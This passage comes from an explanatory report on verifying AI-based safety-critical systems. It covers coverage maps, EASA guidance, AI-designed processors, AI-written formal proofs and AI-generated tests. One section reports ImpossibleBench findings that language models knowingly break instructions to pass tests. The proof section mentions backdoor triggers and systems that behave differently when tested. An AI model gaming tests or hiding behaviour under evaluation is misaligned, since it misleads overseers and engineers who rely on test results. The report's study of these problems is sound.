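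They also write that the 60 per cent reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is doubtful even when the other aircraft is flying level. Suppose an aircraft is 150 feet below another and descending at 300 feet per minute. If it keeps descending, it will pass 275 feet below the other in 25 seconds. If the network wrongly advises a climb, the aircraft will need only six seconds at 1,500 feet per minute to reach the other's height. The map has no bucket for this encounter because the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, but a test of an advisory system should look for this kind of mistake. The exclusion is safe only if the pilot keeps descending and the system does not interfere.

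Stefani and colleagues compared the map with 1.97 million rows of simulation data from their earlier work. The rows filled 6,455 of the map's 192,000 buckets, or 3.36 per cent. In the smaller map, they filled 2,001 of 76,416 buckets, or 2.62 per cent, so more than two thirds of the filled buckets were among those that the method removes. Low coverage is unsurprising because the earlier simulations were not designed for it, but the result shows that the number of runs is a poor measure of their variety.

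A script then lists the 74,415 empty buckets. Engineers can turn each into a height, a vertical speed and a time, simulate the encounter and measure coverage again. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a filled bucket shows only that somebody tried the situation, not that the advice was right. They add that the network may treat two encounters in distant buckets as almost the same and two in neighbouring buckets as very different, so an even grid of flight conditions may test the network unevenly.

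### What EASA asks for

The study is a response to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft in the EU. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA expects the test data for an AI component to cover the whole operational design domain, with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness means that no part of the domain lacks data. Representativeness means that situations occur in the data in realistic proportions. These aims conflict. A team that runs one test in every bucket gives a near miss as much weight as ordinary flight, so it needs either a second data set or a way to reweight the results.

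Stefani and colleagues treat completeness as a requirement to fill every bucket. EASA is less strict. It suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each as one possible method, and says that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. It also asks engineers to evaluate the trained network "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters".

If this means all-pairs testing, the five variables of VerticalCAS need 19,280 buckets at the study's resolution. That is about a quarter of the number in the study's final three-variable map, which leaves out the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice. But whether two aircraft are on a collision course depends on height, vertical speed and time together, so tests that cover only pairs could miss important cases. A sensible team would fill the three-variable map and also cover all pairs of the five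 variables.

EASA also wants evidence that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the network anywhere in the domain, and it asks for tests under harsh conditions and with inputs from outside the domain. Its list of final checks for a trained network includes coverage of requirements and operating conditions, but not neuron coverage. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that the guidance sets high-level objectives but gives limited help with turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its AI component.

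At first, EASA will accept AI components only if they are outside the highest levels of criticality and do not continue to learn in service. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations in which no person may be present.

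### Runs that differ and faults that are trade-offs

A coverage map assumes that each test has a definite result, but two runs of a trained system with the same settings can end differently. The network may use random numbers, or the simulator may deliver a camera image a few milliseconds later in one run than in the other. When another vehicle cuts in closely, either difference can decide whether the car crashes.

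Engineers need to repeat a failed run exactly so that they can record more detail or change one thing at a time. If they move another vehicle one metre further away and every random choice changes too, they will not know which change prevented the crash. Hollander recommends controlling the simulator's timing precisely and fixing the random seeds for both the AI and the test.

But a fixed seed produces only one of a scenario's possible outcomes. Suppose a car crashes in 5 per cent of runs of a certain cut-in. A single run per bucket will miss the fault 19 times out of 20, and ten runs will still miss it 60 per cent of the time. If the car passes once after retraining, that is almost no evidence that the fault is fixed, because the car would have passed 95 per cent of the time without retraining. Engineers need 59 clean runs with different seeds to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the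 failure rate has fallen below 5 per cent. They should therefore fix the seeds to investigate a failure and vary them to measure how often it happens.

For many kinds of behaviour, a single run can't be called right or wrong. Every car has to brake hard occasionally, for example. Checkers for such behaviour therefore compare rates, which takes many events. Suppose a new version has 30 per cent more near-collisions in a week than the old one, over the same distance in similar traffic. If the numbers are 10 and 13, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about two times in three. If they are 100 and 130, the chance is only about one in 20, and the new version deserves a closer look.

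Hollander calls many of the resulting faults trade-off bugs. A car that shares the road with people will be involved in some harm whatever it does, so its developers try to minimise the total. For example, a team might train its car to brake earlier for cut-ins. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fall from 10 to 4 per million kilometres, but collisions from behind rise from 20 to 30. The total rises from 30 to 34, but the new version may still be better if collisions from behind are much milder. Somebody has to decide how bad each kind of collision is, because filling more coverage buckets can't settle that, and the decision belongs in the specification.

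Trade-offs are harder to control in a trained system. A programmer who changes the braking distance in a conventional planner can usually identify what else depends on it. But retraining a network adjusts many of its weights at once, so training on more cut-ins could make the car hesitate when merging. This is another reason to verify each new version in full.

Some checkers also need exceptions. A car must not cross a solid line unless that is the only way to avoid a person who has run into the road. Without this exception, the checker would report a good manoeuvre as a fault. If developers also used the checker for scoring in reinforcement learning, the car would learn to hit the person rather than cross the line.

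### One map for training and testing

Foretellix points out that engineers can use a coverage map to choose training data as well as tests. They can begin before they know of any faults, by listing the situations the car should handle and collecting examples of each. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 cut-ins on dry roads by day and 40 on wet roads at night. The map would show the shortage, and engineers could then search older recordings for more examples, create variations of the 40 they have, or generate new ones in a simulator.

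Later they use the map for repairs. When the car fails a test, they work out which wider area the failure belongs to before training the car on more examples. If the car hit a motorcycle that cut in at night on a bend, the area might be all narrow vehicles in poor light. Training on examples from that whole area is more likely to fix the problem than training on the one failed run.

The argument is plausible, but Foretellix sells tools for both jobs and offers no measurements of the benefit. The DeepXplore experiments provide some evidence, since retraining on the generated pictures raised accuracy by up to 3 per cent compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial ones. However, the networks were small, and the gain was in accuracy on their tasks, not in safety on the road. Filling the map evenly can also introduce errors. If half the training examples contain a close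 cut-in, the network may predict cut-ins far too often and brake for vehicles that stay in their lane.

Training a system on the tests it failed also makes those tests weaker evidence of its safety. Suppose a car fails 20 of 1,000 final tests, the team trains it on those 20, and it then passes all 1,000. If the training fixed the underlying problem in only half of the 20 cases, the car would still fail about 10 of 1,000 new tests. EASA warns that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test data and require a new, independent set.

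Tests can lose value even if nobody trains on them. If 20 versions of a network all fail in 1 per cent of situations, they will fail about 10 of the same 1,000 tests on average, but the luckiest will fail only about 5. A team that picks this version and reports its score will make it look twice as safe as it is. EASA therefore distinguishes three sets of data: training data, validation data for comparing versions during development, and test data for the final check. It wants the test data to come from real operation where possible, with synthetic data for cases such as flight beyond normal limits.

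For safety-related uses, EASA states that the test data should have no data point in common with the other two sets. Generated scenarios can meet this requirement and still be nearly identical. A cut-in at 12.0 metres and one at 12.1 metres are different data points, but a car trained on the first will almost certainly pass the second. Engineers can make the test more independent by holding back whole groups of scenarios, such as certain junctions, types of vehicle or combinations of conditions, and by using a different simulator or a track for part of the final test.

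Even then, training and the final test will both miss anything the shared map leaves out. If nobody has listed the loose trailer, the car will not encounter it in either, and coverage will still be 100 per cent in both. Some of the final test scenarios therefore have to come from outside the map, for example from randomly chosen recordings that were not used to build it.

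## 2023 to 2026: AI writes chips and software, and tests and proofs check them

In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, a Chinese research team used training to design a processor (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023). Their program received only examples of inputs and the outputs a correct processor produces, with no circuit code or written specification. Chip companies have many such examples in their old test collections. The result was an ordinary logic circuit that a factory could manufacture, with no neural network in it.

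For each output of the circuit, the program first guesses that the output is always 0 or always 1. It draws sample examples and keeps the guess if they all agree with it. Otherwise it picks one input, splits the problem into the cases where that input is 0 and those where it is 1, and repeats the procedure on each half. The splits form a tree, and the program merges branches that behave alike on every sample, which keeps the tree to about a million nodes. The processor has 1,798 input variables, so a complete table of its behaviour would need more than 10⁵⁴¹ rows.

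The design took less than five hours, compared with about 5,000 hours of human work on an equivalent processor. The manufactured chip ran at 300 MHz, booted Linux and was about as fast as an Intel 80486SX from 1991.

The design method includes testing, since it uses samples to determine when a branch is finished. Cheng and colleagues took their accuracy target from Intel's Pentium 4, for which engineers ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each. The target allows about one error in 10¹³. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate by random sampling would require 30 trillion examples without an error.

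Random samples also miss rare inputs. Suppose an output should be 1 only when two 32-bit numbers are equal. If the program draws a million random pairs, there is a 99.98 per cent chance that none of them match. It would then treat the output as always 0, and the processor could never carry out the instruction "jump if these numbers are equal". This chip boots Linux, which it could not do with that fault, but it could have a similar fault in a situation that Linux never creates. The team can add examples on which the design failed, but only after somebody has found the failure. The team could not use formal proof during the design, because it needs a formal specification and they had only examples. A successor, *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (2025), extended the method to superscalar processors, which start several instructions at once and so must track which ones depend on each other's results.

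The agents of 2026 work more like human engineers. Krishna and colleagues' agent wrote circuit code from its 219-word brief, wrote a test environment, fixed the bugs it found there and adjusted the layout until signals arrived on time at 1.48 GHz. Since the same agent wrote the design and the tests, one misreading of the brief could affect both. The risk is modest for this processor because it uses RISC-V, a public instruction set with independent reference models, but a new brake controller would have no such model until someone wrote one.

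In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents extended a simple processor and tried it on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like a new design. A person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. A coordinating model wrote each task, including the files to change, the tests to pass and the computing budget, and a worker agent carried it out. The worker agents' log lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and 4 runs on the board. Real hardware can expose faults that a simulator misses, but four runs cover very few situations, and the results went back to the agents to guide the next change.

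These processors show that AI can turn examples or a short brief into a working processor of modest speed, but none of them is safety-critical. A carmaker that wanted to use one in a brake controller would still have to produce nearly all the evidence that it is safe.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

Suppose a team asks a language model to write an emergency braking rule. The car should brake whenever it is less than two seconds from a collision:

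brake if gap < 2 × closing speed

with the gap in metres and the closing speed in metres per second. The team supplies four tests, all at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The code should brake at gaps of 5 and 19 metres, but not at 21 or 50. A simpler rule, "brake if the gap is below 20 metres", passes all four. If the closing speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h), however, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to avoid the other vehicle. With the simpler rule it starts at 20 metres and hits the vehicle at about 46 km/h.

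That model may have misunderstood the task, but models also sometimes pass tests by knowingly departing from their instructions. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens, using programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by violating them. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one group based on real software projects. The rate is presumably lower on ordinary tasks, which a model can pass by following the instructions, and newer models may behave differently. But the measured rate is high enough that a team should not treat a pass on visible tests as proof that the code does what they asked.

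The simplest defence is to keep some tests hidden from the model. If the code passes all 200 visible tests but only 170 of 200 hidden ones, the visible score was 15 percentage points too high. Hidden tests lose their value, though, if the team sends the model a detailed report of each failure.

Fresh random tests stay useful longer because the generator makes new ones every time. If it picks gaps up to 100 metres and closing speeds up to 30 m/s uniformly, about one test in six distinguishes the correct braking rule from the 20-metre shortcut. The chance that fifty tests all miss the difference is about 1 in 9,000. But if the generator's constraints fix the closing speed at 10 m/s, even a million fresh tests will miss the shortcut.

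Engineers can also measure how well their tests detect faults. In mutation testing, they run the tests on many slightly altered copies of the code, called mutants. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Here are eight mutants of the braking rule. The first test set has two tests, with gaps of 5 and 50 metres at 10 m/s. The second test set adds gaps of 19 and 21 metres at 10 m/s, and a gap of 30 metres at 20 m/s, where the car should brake.

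| Change to the rule | Two tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|
| "<" becomes ">" | caught | caught |
| Always brake | caught | caught |
| Never brake | caught | caught |
| 2 becomes 3 | missed | caught |
| 2 becomes 1 | missed | caught |
| "×" becomes "+" | missed | caught |
| Closing speed fixed at 10 | missed | caught |
| "<" becomes "≤" | missed | missed |
| Mutation score | 3/8 = 37.5% | 7/8 = 87.5% |

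The first two tests achieve 100 per cent branch coverage because the code brakes in one and not in the other, but they miss five of the eight mutants. The seventh mutant is the 20-metre shortcut, which only the test at 20 m/s catches. The last mutant differs from the original only when the gap is exactly twice the closing speed, so a sensible team would ignore it. Some mutants always behave exactly like the original, and engineers have to remove them from the count.

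Like code coverage, mutation testing can't reveal missing code, such as a response to a failed distance sensor.

Mutants can also give an AI practice at repairing circuits. Das, Jha and colleagues, in *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, planted bugs in an open-source processor and gave a language model the assertions that failed as a result. The language model proposed repairs, and a model checker, which looks for violations in every state a circuit can reach, rejected any that still broke an assertion. The method repaired up to 98 per cent of single-line bugs and 93 per cent of bugs spread over several lines.

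It is much harder to pass a model checker with a shortcut than to pass a list of tests, because the model checker covers every possible input. But the assertions have to express the whole requirement. For example, a buffer that never accepts any packet satisfies the rule "a full buffer never accepts another packet".

### The case for proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in an AI system whose failure could be catastrophic. Testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a fault that responds only to a secret trigger, and cryptography can make such a fault extremely hard to find from outside the system. A system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Conditions also change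 after the tests end. For example, a million safe miles by automated cars would be weaker evidence of safety if human drivers then became more aggressive around them.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent now collapse per decade, an improvement the paper attributes to better theory. It calls for developers to show a similar understanding of AI through a quantitative guarantee with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

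The braking rule is simple enough to show how this works. For the world model, assume that the closing speed v stays constant until the car brakes, that the car then slows at 6 metres per second squared, and that there is no delay. The specification is that the gap never reaches zero. To shed a closing speed of v, the car needs v²/12 metres. The rule starts the braking at 2v metres, so the car stops in time if

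v²/12 < 2v

which means v < 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. Below that speed the proof covers every case, including all those that nobody tested. Above it the proof fails and produces a counterexample. At 30 m/s the car needs 75 metres and the rule provides 60.

All five tests missed this fault. Random tests that compare the code with the two-second rule would also miss it, however many were run, because the rule itself is wrong at high speeds. A simulated run at 30 m/s would have found it if the checker looked for a crash. Unlike a simulated run, the proof finds the exact limit and rules out failures below it, provided that the world model is right.

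Human behaviour is harder to model than brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible actions and proving safety for every one of them. For example, the set might include the vehicle ahead braking at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, the car behind then needs a gap of about 19 metres, plus the distance it covers before its brakes respond. If the set also includes the vehicle ahead stopping instantly, as it might after hitting a wall, the 19 metres becomes 75. A car that always left that much space would be safer in that situation, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap. So the engineers have to decide which behaviour to leave out of the model, much as they decide which buckets to leave out of a coverage map.

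Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that no model of the world is accurate enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method depends on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can understand the world well enough to carry out dangerous plans, people can build an adequate model of it. This last argument is the weakest, because a plan that works nine times in ten can be dangerous, but a guarantee needs a model that is wrong far less often than one time in ten.

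How much less often follows from an example in their own footnotes. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system with a proof for n steps stays within its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and any error in the model could be fatal. To meet the European Commission's indicative target of one death in ten million hours, ε can be no higher than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹². If engineers could show this only by watching for errors on the road, they would need about 1.1 trillion error-free steps under the 3/n rule. That is 30 million hours of driving, as much as they would need to test the car directly.

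A proof therefore saves road testing only where engineers have another reason to trust the world model, such as physics or a deliberately pessimistic assumption. They have one for brakes and tyres but not for pedestrians. A model of the brakes also stays valid after the team retrains the driving software, whereas miles driven by the old version lose much of their value as evidence.

### What AI proved in 2026

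Until recently, cost was the main practical objection to proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to remove it. A language model can write a nonsensical proof, but a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs, and the model then tries again. The model doesn't have to be honest or competent, as long as the checker is sound and the statement to prove is the right one.

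Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with another company, Theorem. People had written the libraries, and Claude wrote the proofs and some repairs. The statements to prove came from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it vast numbers of random inputs. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has at least one harness, a short program that passes the input to the library.

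*Pre-QED* (2026) explains the procedure. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program and adds checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes. Software then combines this program with a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes, whatever the input. No person writes any part of this statement. Claude writes a proof in the Rocq language, and Rocq's kernel, the small trusted part of the system, checks it.

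According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 harnesses and inputs smaller than 64 MB. They assume a RISC-V processor, a single thread of execution and a fixed amount of memory. The number of inputs they cover has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never come close to trying them all. The work took a few weeks.

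Along the way, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, even though these libraries already had random tests. This is good evidence that proofs catch faults that long testing misses, at least for memory errors and crashes. But each harness uses its library in only one way, and *Pre-QED* shows that a proof based on a harness can hold while the library is still buggy. If a harness only opens images, its proof doesn't cover a program that opens an image and then resizes it. On a coverage map, the proof covers one bucket completely and leaves the others empty, so engineers still need to check which ways of using the library they have covered.

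A program can also run without crashing and produce wrong results. An image decoder that returns a black rectangle for every file would satisfy a no-crash proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that faults that break the implicit rules of how software should work rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In a car, a program that reports the wrong distance is at least as dangerous as one that crashes, because a backup system can detect a crash more easily.

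*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind in November 2026, goes beyond crashes and describes agents that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. These include forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean. Lean checks those lines, so people do not need to read them, but they do need to trust about 26,000 lines that define the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

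EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof was again limited in scope, covering a program for one-to-one sessions and messages but not the whole Signal library. Schock (2026), in a German article titled *AlphaProof Code*, reports that DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the copy was insecure.

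This is mutation testing applied to a specification. If a proof still succeeds after someone adds a serious bug, the specification is too weak. Two bugs are a small sample, though, because a specification that would expose only half of all such bugs has a one in four chance of exposing both.

Both projects examined the compiled program that the processor runs, so a bug in the compiler could not invalidate the result. Engineers have begun to do the same for x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Frontier models did this work with guidance from human experts.

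None of this software is safety-critical, but the work needed to prove software correct has fallen sharply, and that work was the same obstacle for brake software as for messaging apps.

### Errors in the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, the work shifts to deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this view. In one of their examples, an Anthropic engineer had an AI write a mathematical version of some software and got 16 repairs from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but such an exercise does not establish that the software is correct, because the AI chose the properties to prove and the proofs apply to its version of the software.

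*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) proposes abolishing the phrase "formally verified software" and having engineers name the properties they proved and the assumptions they made. People used to assume that a verified system had meaningful properties because experts spent years on the work and other experts reviewed it. Even then, well-known verified systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of verified software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can read. Outsiders can also judge a failed test more easily than a proof, because anyone can repeat the test and see the fault, while judging a proof requires understanding the definitions behind it.

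A specification can be so weak that every program satisfies it. It might apply only to inputs that cannot occur, or allow every possible output. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

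Random tests are good at exposing a weak specification, and they don't require a proof. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, with repeated numbers allowed. For the input 3, 1, 2, the only correct output is 1, 2, 3. But ten of the 27 possible lists of three numbers from 1 to 3 are in ascending order, so the specification accepts nine wrong outputs, including 1, 1, 2. Each randomly generated list has a one in three chance of revealing the gap, and the chance that ten lists all miss it is less than 2 per cent.

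The computer scientist Ilya Sergey and a colleague tried this approach on specifications that language models had written in Lean. Sergey's blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that it worked surprisingly well, and better than symbolic methods, which try to prove that a specification gives the right result on each example. It also found gaps in about 10 per cent of the specifications in widely cited benchmarks. People, not AI, had written those, which suggests that experts also leave gaps in specifications they publish for others to use. Sergey adds that people are still better than machines at turning an informal description into a precise specification.

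*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) builds such tests into a system called LeetProof, which turns a plain-language description into a program with a proof. A language model drafts a specification and about ten test cases. Lean checks that the draft is well formed, another AI reviews it, and LeetProof then runs random tests to look for gaps. The developers also tried the symbolic approach, but even simple proofs took a lot of effort to construct. Because the same model writes the specification and the test cases, one misunderstanding can affect both.

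Many requirements are still hard to translate into formal specifications. In *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,413 tests from real Python projects. Each test used generated inputs to check a general property that the software should have. Their agents could turn 2,623 of the tests, or 35 per cent, into Lean specifications. The difficulties included working out which property the programmer had in mind and handling code that changes things outside itself. Programmers had already expressed these properties precisely enough to test, whereas a requirement such as "Do not block the wheelchair ramp" must first be made that precise.

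Kim (2026), in a keynote at a programming-languages conference, recommended checking every important property twice, by proof and by random tests on the real system. Tests may miss a rare exception that a proof would rule out, but they can reveal when a proven property fails on the real system because the model was wrong. Neither method helps with a requirement that nobody has thought of, so finding such spec bugs still requires a search through varied scenarios.

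### Which parts of a car or aircraft suit proof

Proof works best where engineers can state the requirement exactly and describe the surroundings completely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write safety specifications for controllers, for example to keep a robot from colliding with things or a drone within a safe region. Processor arithmetic also suits proof, because its inputs are just numbers. Proof works least well for anything that depends on how the world looks or how people behave. Keles compares software to the parts of a car, where an engine has a well-defined job but there is no formula for a good seat.

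Most parts of a driverless car or an aircraft need both methods, for different questions:

| Part | What engineers can try to prove | What they need scenarios for |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Arithmetic is correct for every pair of numbers | Operation with the real software and the other chips |
| Software that decodes sensor messages | No message can crash it | Sensors that report something false |
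| Braking rule | The car stops in time if its data and brakes are as assumed | Wet roads, worn brakes, objects detected late |
| Camera perception | Very little | Darkness, rain, dirt on the lens, unusual vehicles |
| Collision advice for pilots | Following the advice avoids a collision within set limits of speed and climb | Pilots who respond late or do something else |
| Remote assistance | A stopped car waits until it receives an answer | Wrong answers and long queues |

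Which parts engineers try to prove and which they test also depends on how the system is built. If perception passes a list of objects to a separate planner, engineers can try to prove that the planner keeps the vehicle at a safe distance from every object on the list, and use scenarios to test whether the list is correct. An end-to-end network has no such list. If a rule-based backup can override the network, engineers can try to prove that the backup behaves safely, but that guarantee depends on how accurate the backup's own information about the road is.

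Even when a part is well suited to proof, someone has to supply the right conditions. For example, engineers could have used the Ariane 4 rocket's range of horizontal speeds to prove that the guidance software on Ariane 5 never produced a number too large to convert. The proof would have been valid for those speeds, but Ariane 5 would still have broken up.

Scenario tests can check the assumptions a proof relies on. If a proof assumes that the car can always brake at 6 m/s², engineers can turn that assumption into a checker and run it in every track test and on every hard stop the fleet records. A hard stop at 5 m/s² on a wet road then fails the check even if nobody was in the way, because at that rate the two-second rule is safe only up to a closing speed of 20 m/s instead of 24 m/s.

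## 2023 to 2026: AI does more of the checking

A company that can get a processor design in 12 hours, or a new version of a driving network every month, has to check them at a similar pace. Engineers therefore use AI for more of the verification loop. AI does best on tasks where a tool such as a simulator quickly shows whether it has succeeded, such as reaching a coverage bucket that no test has hit, and worse at deciding what counts as correct behaviour. If an AI also produced the design, the AI checking it may make the same mistakes.

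### Filling the coverage map

An AI agent fills coverage buckets much as an engineer does, by writing a test, running the simulator, reading the coverage report and writing another test for the gaps. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes several such systems for chips. LLM4DV picks some of the unfilled buckets and prompts a language model for inputs that would reach them. VerilogReader also gives the model the circuit's source code, so that it can identify inputs that lead to a branch no test has taken.

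Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, used an AI agent to write tests for three small circuits: a buffer, a serial transmitter and a bridge between two kinds of on-chip connection. Functional coverage started at 91.7, 88.9 and 67.4 per cent and reached 100 per cent within eight rounds in every logged run. The agent took its coverage figures from the simulator's report, not from the model's output. But Vedantam did not compare the agent with another method, and more random tests might have reached the same coverage. Vedantam also built a separate monitor that checks whether data arrives intact, which found a bug in Vedantam's own test code. The monitor is not yet connected to the AI-written tests, so it has not checked the data in those runs.

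A study that compared its method with baselines found smaller gains. *Iterative LLM-Based Assertion Generation Using Syntax–Semantic Representations for Functional Coverage–Guided Verification* (2026) presents CoverAssert, which matches each AI-written assertion to the function it checks in the specification, then has the AI write assertions for the functions that have none. The researchers added CoverAssert to two existing assertion generators and tested both on four open-source designs. On average, branch coverage improved by 9.57 per cent, statement coverage by 9.64 per cent, and toggle coverage, which counts signals that switch between 0 and 1, by 15.69 per cent. Code coverage measures like these are only a rough guide to how many bugs the assertions would catch.

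Engineers also limit what the model does. *HAVEN* (2026) reports that language models have difficulty writing correct test environments for chips, so its models only plan the environment, and fixed templates generate the components. *Spec2Cov* (2026) describes an agent that writes its first tests from the specification and gets the design's code only when it needs to close the remaining gaps in coverage. Because the agent hasn't read the code when it writes those first tests, it can't copy the designer's mistakes into them.

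### From a sentence to a simulated drive

For driving, language models turn traffic rules, crash reports or a sentence such as "a van cuts in on a wet road" into scenario files that a simulator can run. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that these files can be syntactically valid but make no sense. For example, the van might start behind the car being tested and be 10 metres ahead of it a tenth of a second later. If the car crashed, the engineers could waste a day looking for a fault in the car that doesn't exist.

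In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026), the language model only translates a scenario description into a formal problem, and a conventional solver calculates how the vehicles should move. Foretellix, which sells a rule-based scenario generator, similarly recommends in *The Road to Safety* using fixed checks to filter out AI-generated tests that break the laws of physics or don't produce the requested situation. A solver can guarantee that a van ends up ahead of a car, for example, but it can't correct the language model's mistakes in translating the description.

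*Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that scenario sets generated from crash reports and regulations often contain too many rare cases and too little ordinary driving. This makes them more useful for finding faults than for estimating residual risk.

Testing an end-to-end driving network requires camera images as well as a scenario. A learned world model, which is a neural network trained on recorded drives, generates these images. (The world models in safety proofs are mathematical and have explicit rules.) *WorldLens* (2025) describes a test in which the driving software receives generated video and chooses an action, the simulator updates the car's position, and the world model generates the next image. These steps repeat until the car finishes its route, hits something or leaves the road.

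The generated video changes when the car brakes or steers, unlike a recording. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) combined generated images with other vehicles whose paths were chosen to cause trouble. UniAD and VAD, two widely studied end-to-end driving models, did well in steady traffic, but their scores and completion rates dropped significantly in the adversarial runs.

A world model's results, like any simulator's, depend on how closely it resembles reality. *ZYT-World* (2026) recommends that generated images match the real cameras in number, calibration and resolution, so that differences do not cause perception errors. A world model can also leave out something the scenario contains. If the scenario places a motorcycle ahead but the image shows an empty road, the checker will record a collision that no driver could have avoided. It is more dangerous if the image makes the motorcycle easier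 to see than it would be in real life, because the car then passes the test.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes using a world model both to train a driving network and to test it. Training on one set of scenes substantially lowered the network's collision rate in tests on 1,000 others. The same image generator produced the images for both sets, so part of the improvement may come from the network learning the generator's quirks.

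### Finding out why tests fail

In *AI-Driven Accelerated Bug Discovery and Coverage Closure*, written for the chip-software company Synopsys, Reddy (2026) writes that most verification time in chip projects goes into working out why tests fail. Synopsys's tool identifies which part of a design has changed and uses machine learning to select the tests most likely to expose a new fault, perhaps 10 out of 100. Teams still run the full set later because a change can cause problems far from where engineers made it, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

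After many tests have failed, AI can look for what the failures have in common. In Foretellix's *AI-Driven Analysis of AV Driving Data*, an engineer asks an AI assistant in plain language where the failures cluster, and it might point to lane changes in dense traffic, on curved roads and in poor light. The assistant also finds gaps in coverage. Whether each run passes still depends on fixed rules. Foretellix does not report how often the assistant is right.

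Such a search can easily find patterns that are due to chance. If a tool examines 10,000 combinations of conditions and flags any with a failure rate so high that chance would produce it only once in 1,000 times, it will flag about ten harmless combinations. Engineers can identify these with little effort by running new tests in each flagged combination, since a chance cluster of failures will usually not recur.

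### Why checkers and coverage maps are harder

*Nexus* (2025) reports a manual review of incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, wrote from plain-language descriptions in seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, at least about 80 per cent of the errors were in the expected output rather than the input. This imbalance is understandable, because almost any valid input makes a usable test, but the expected output has to be exactly right. Newer models make fewer mistakes.

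The problem is worse when a model works from code that already contains a fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past changes to three scientific software libraries and planted faults that the libraries' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the library, 2.4 to 4.8 per cent of the tests exposed the fault, while 8 to 17 per cent passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. After several later changes to the library, 83 to 91 per cent of this second group still did so. An engineer who repaired the fault would see these tests fail and might undo the repair.

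Charoosaei and colleagues simulated a developer who accepts AI-written tests without reading them, so careful review should reduce the damage. But *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that human review is unreliable.

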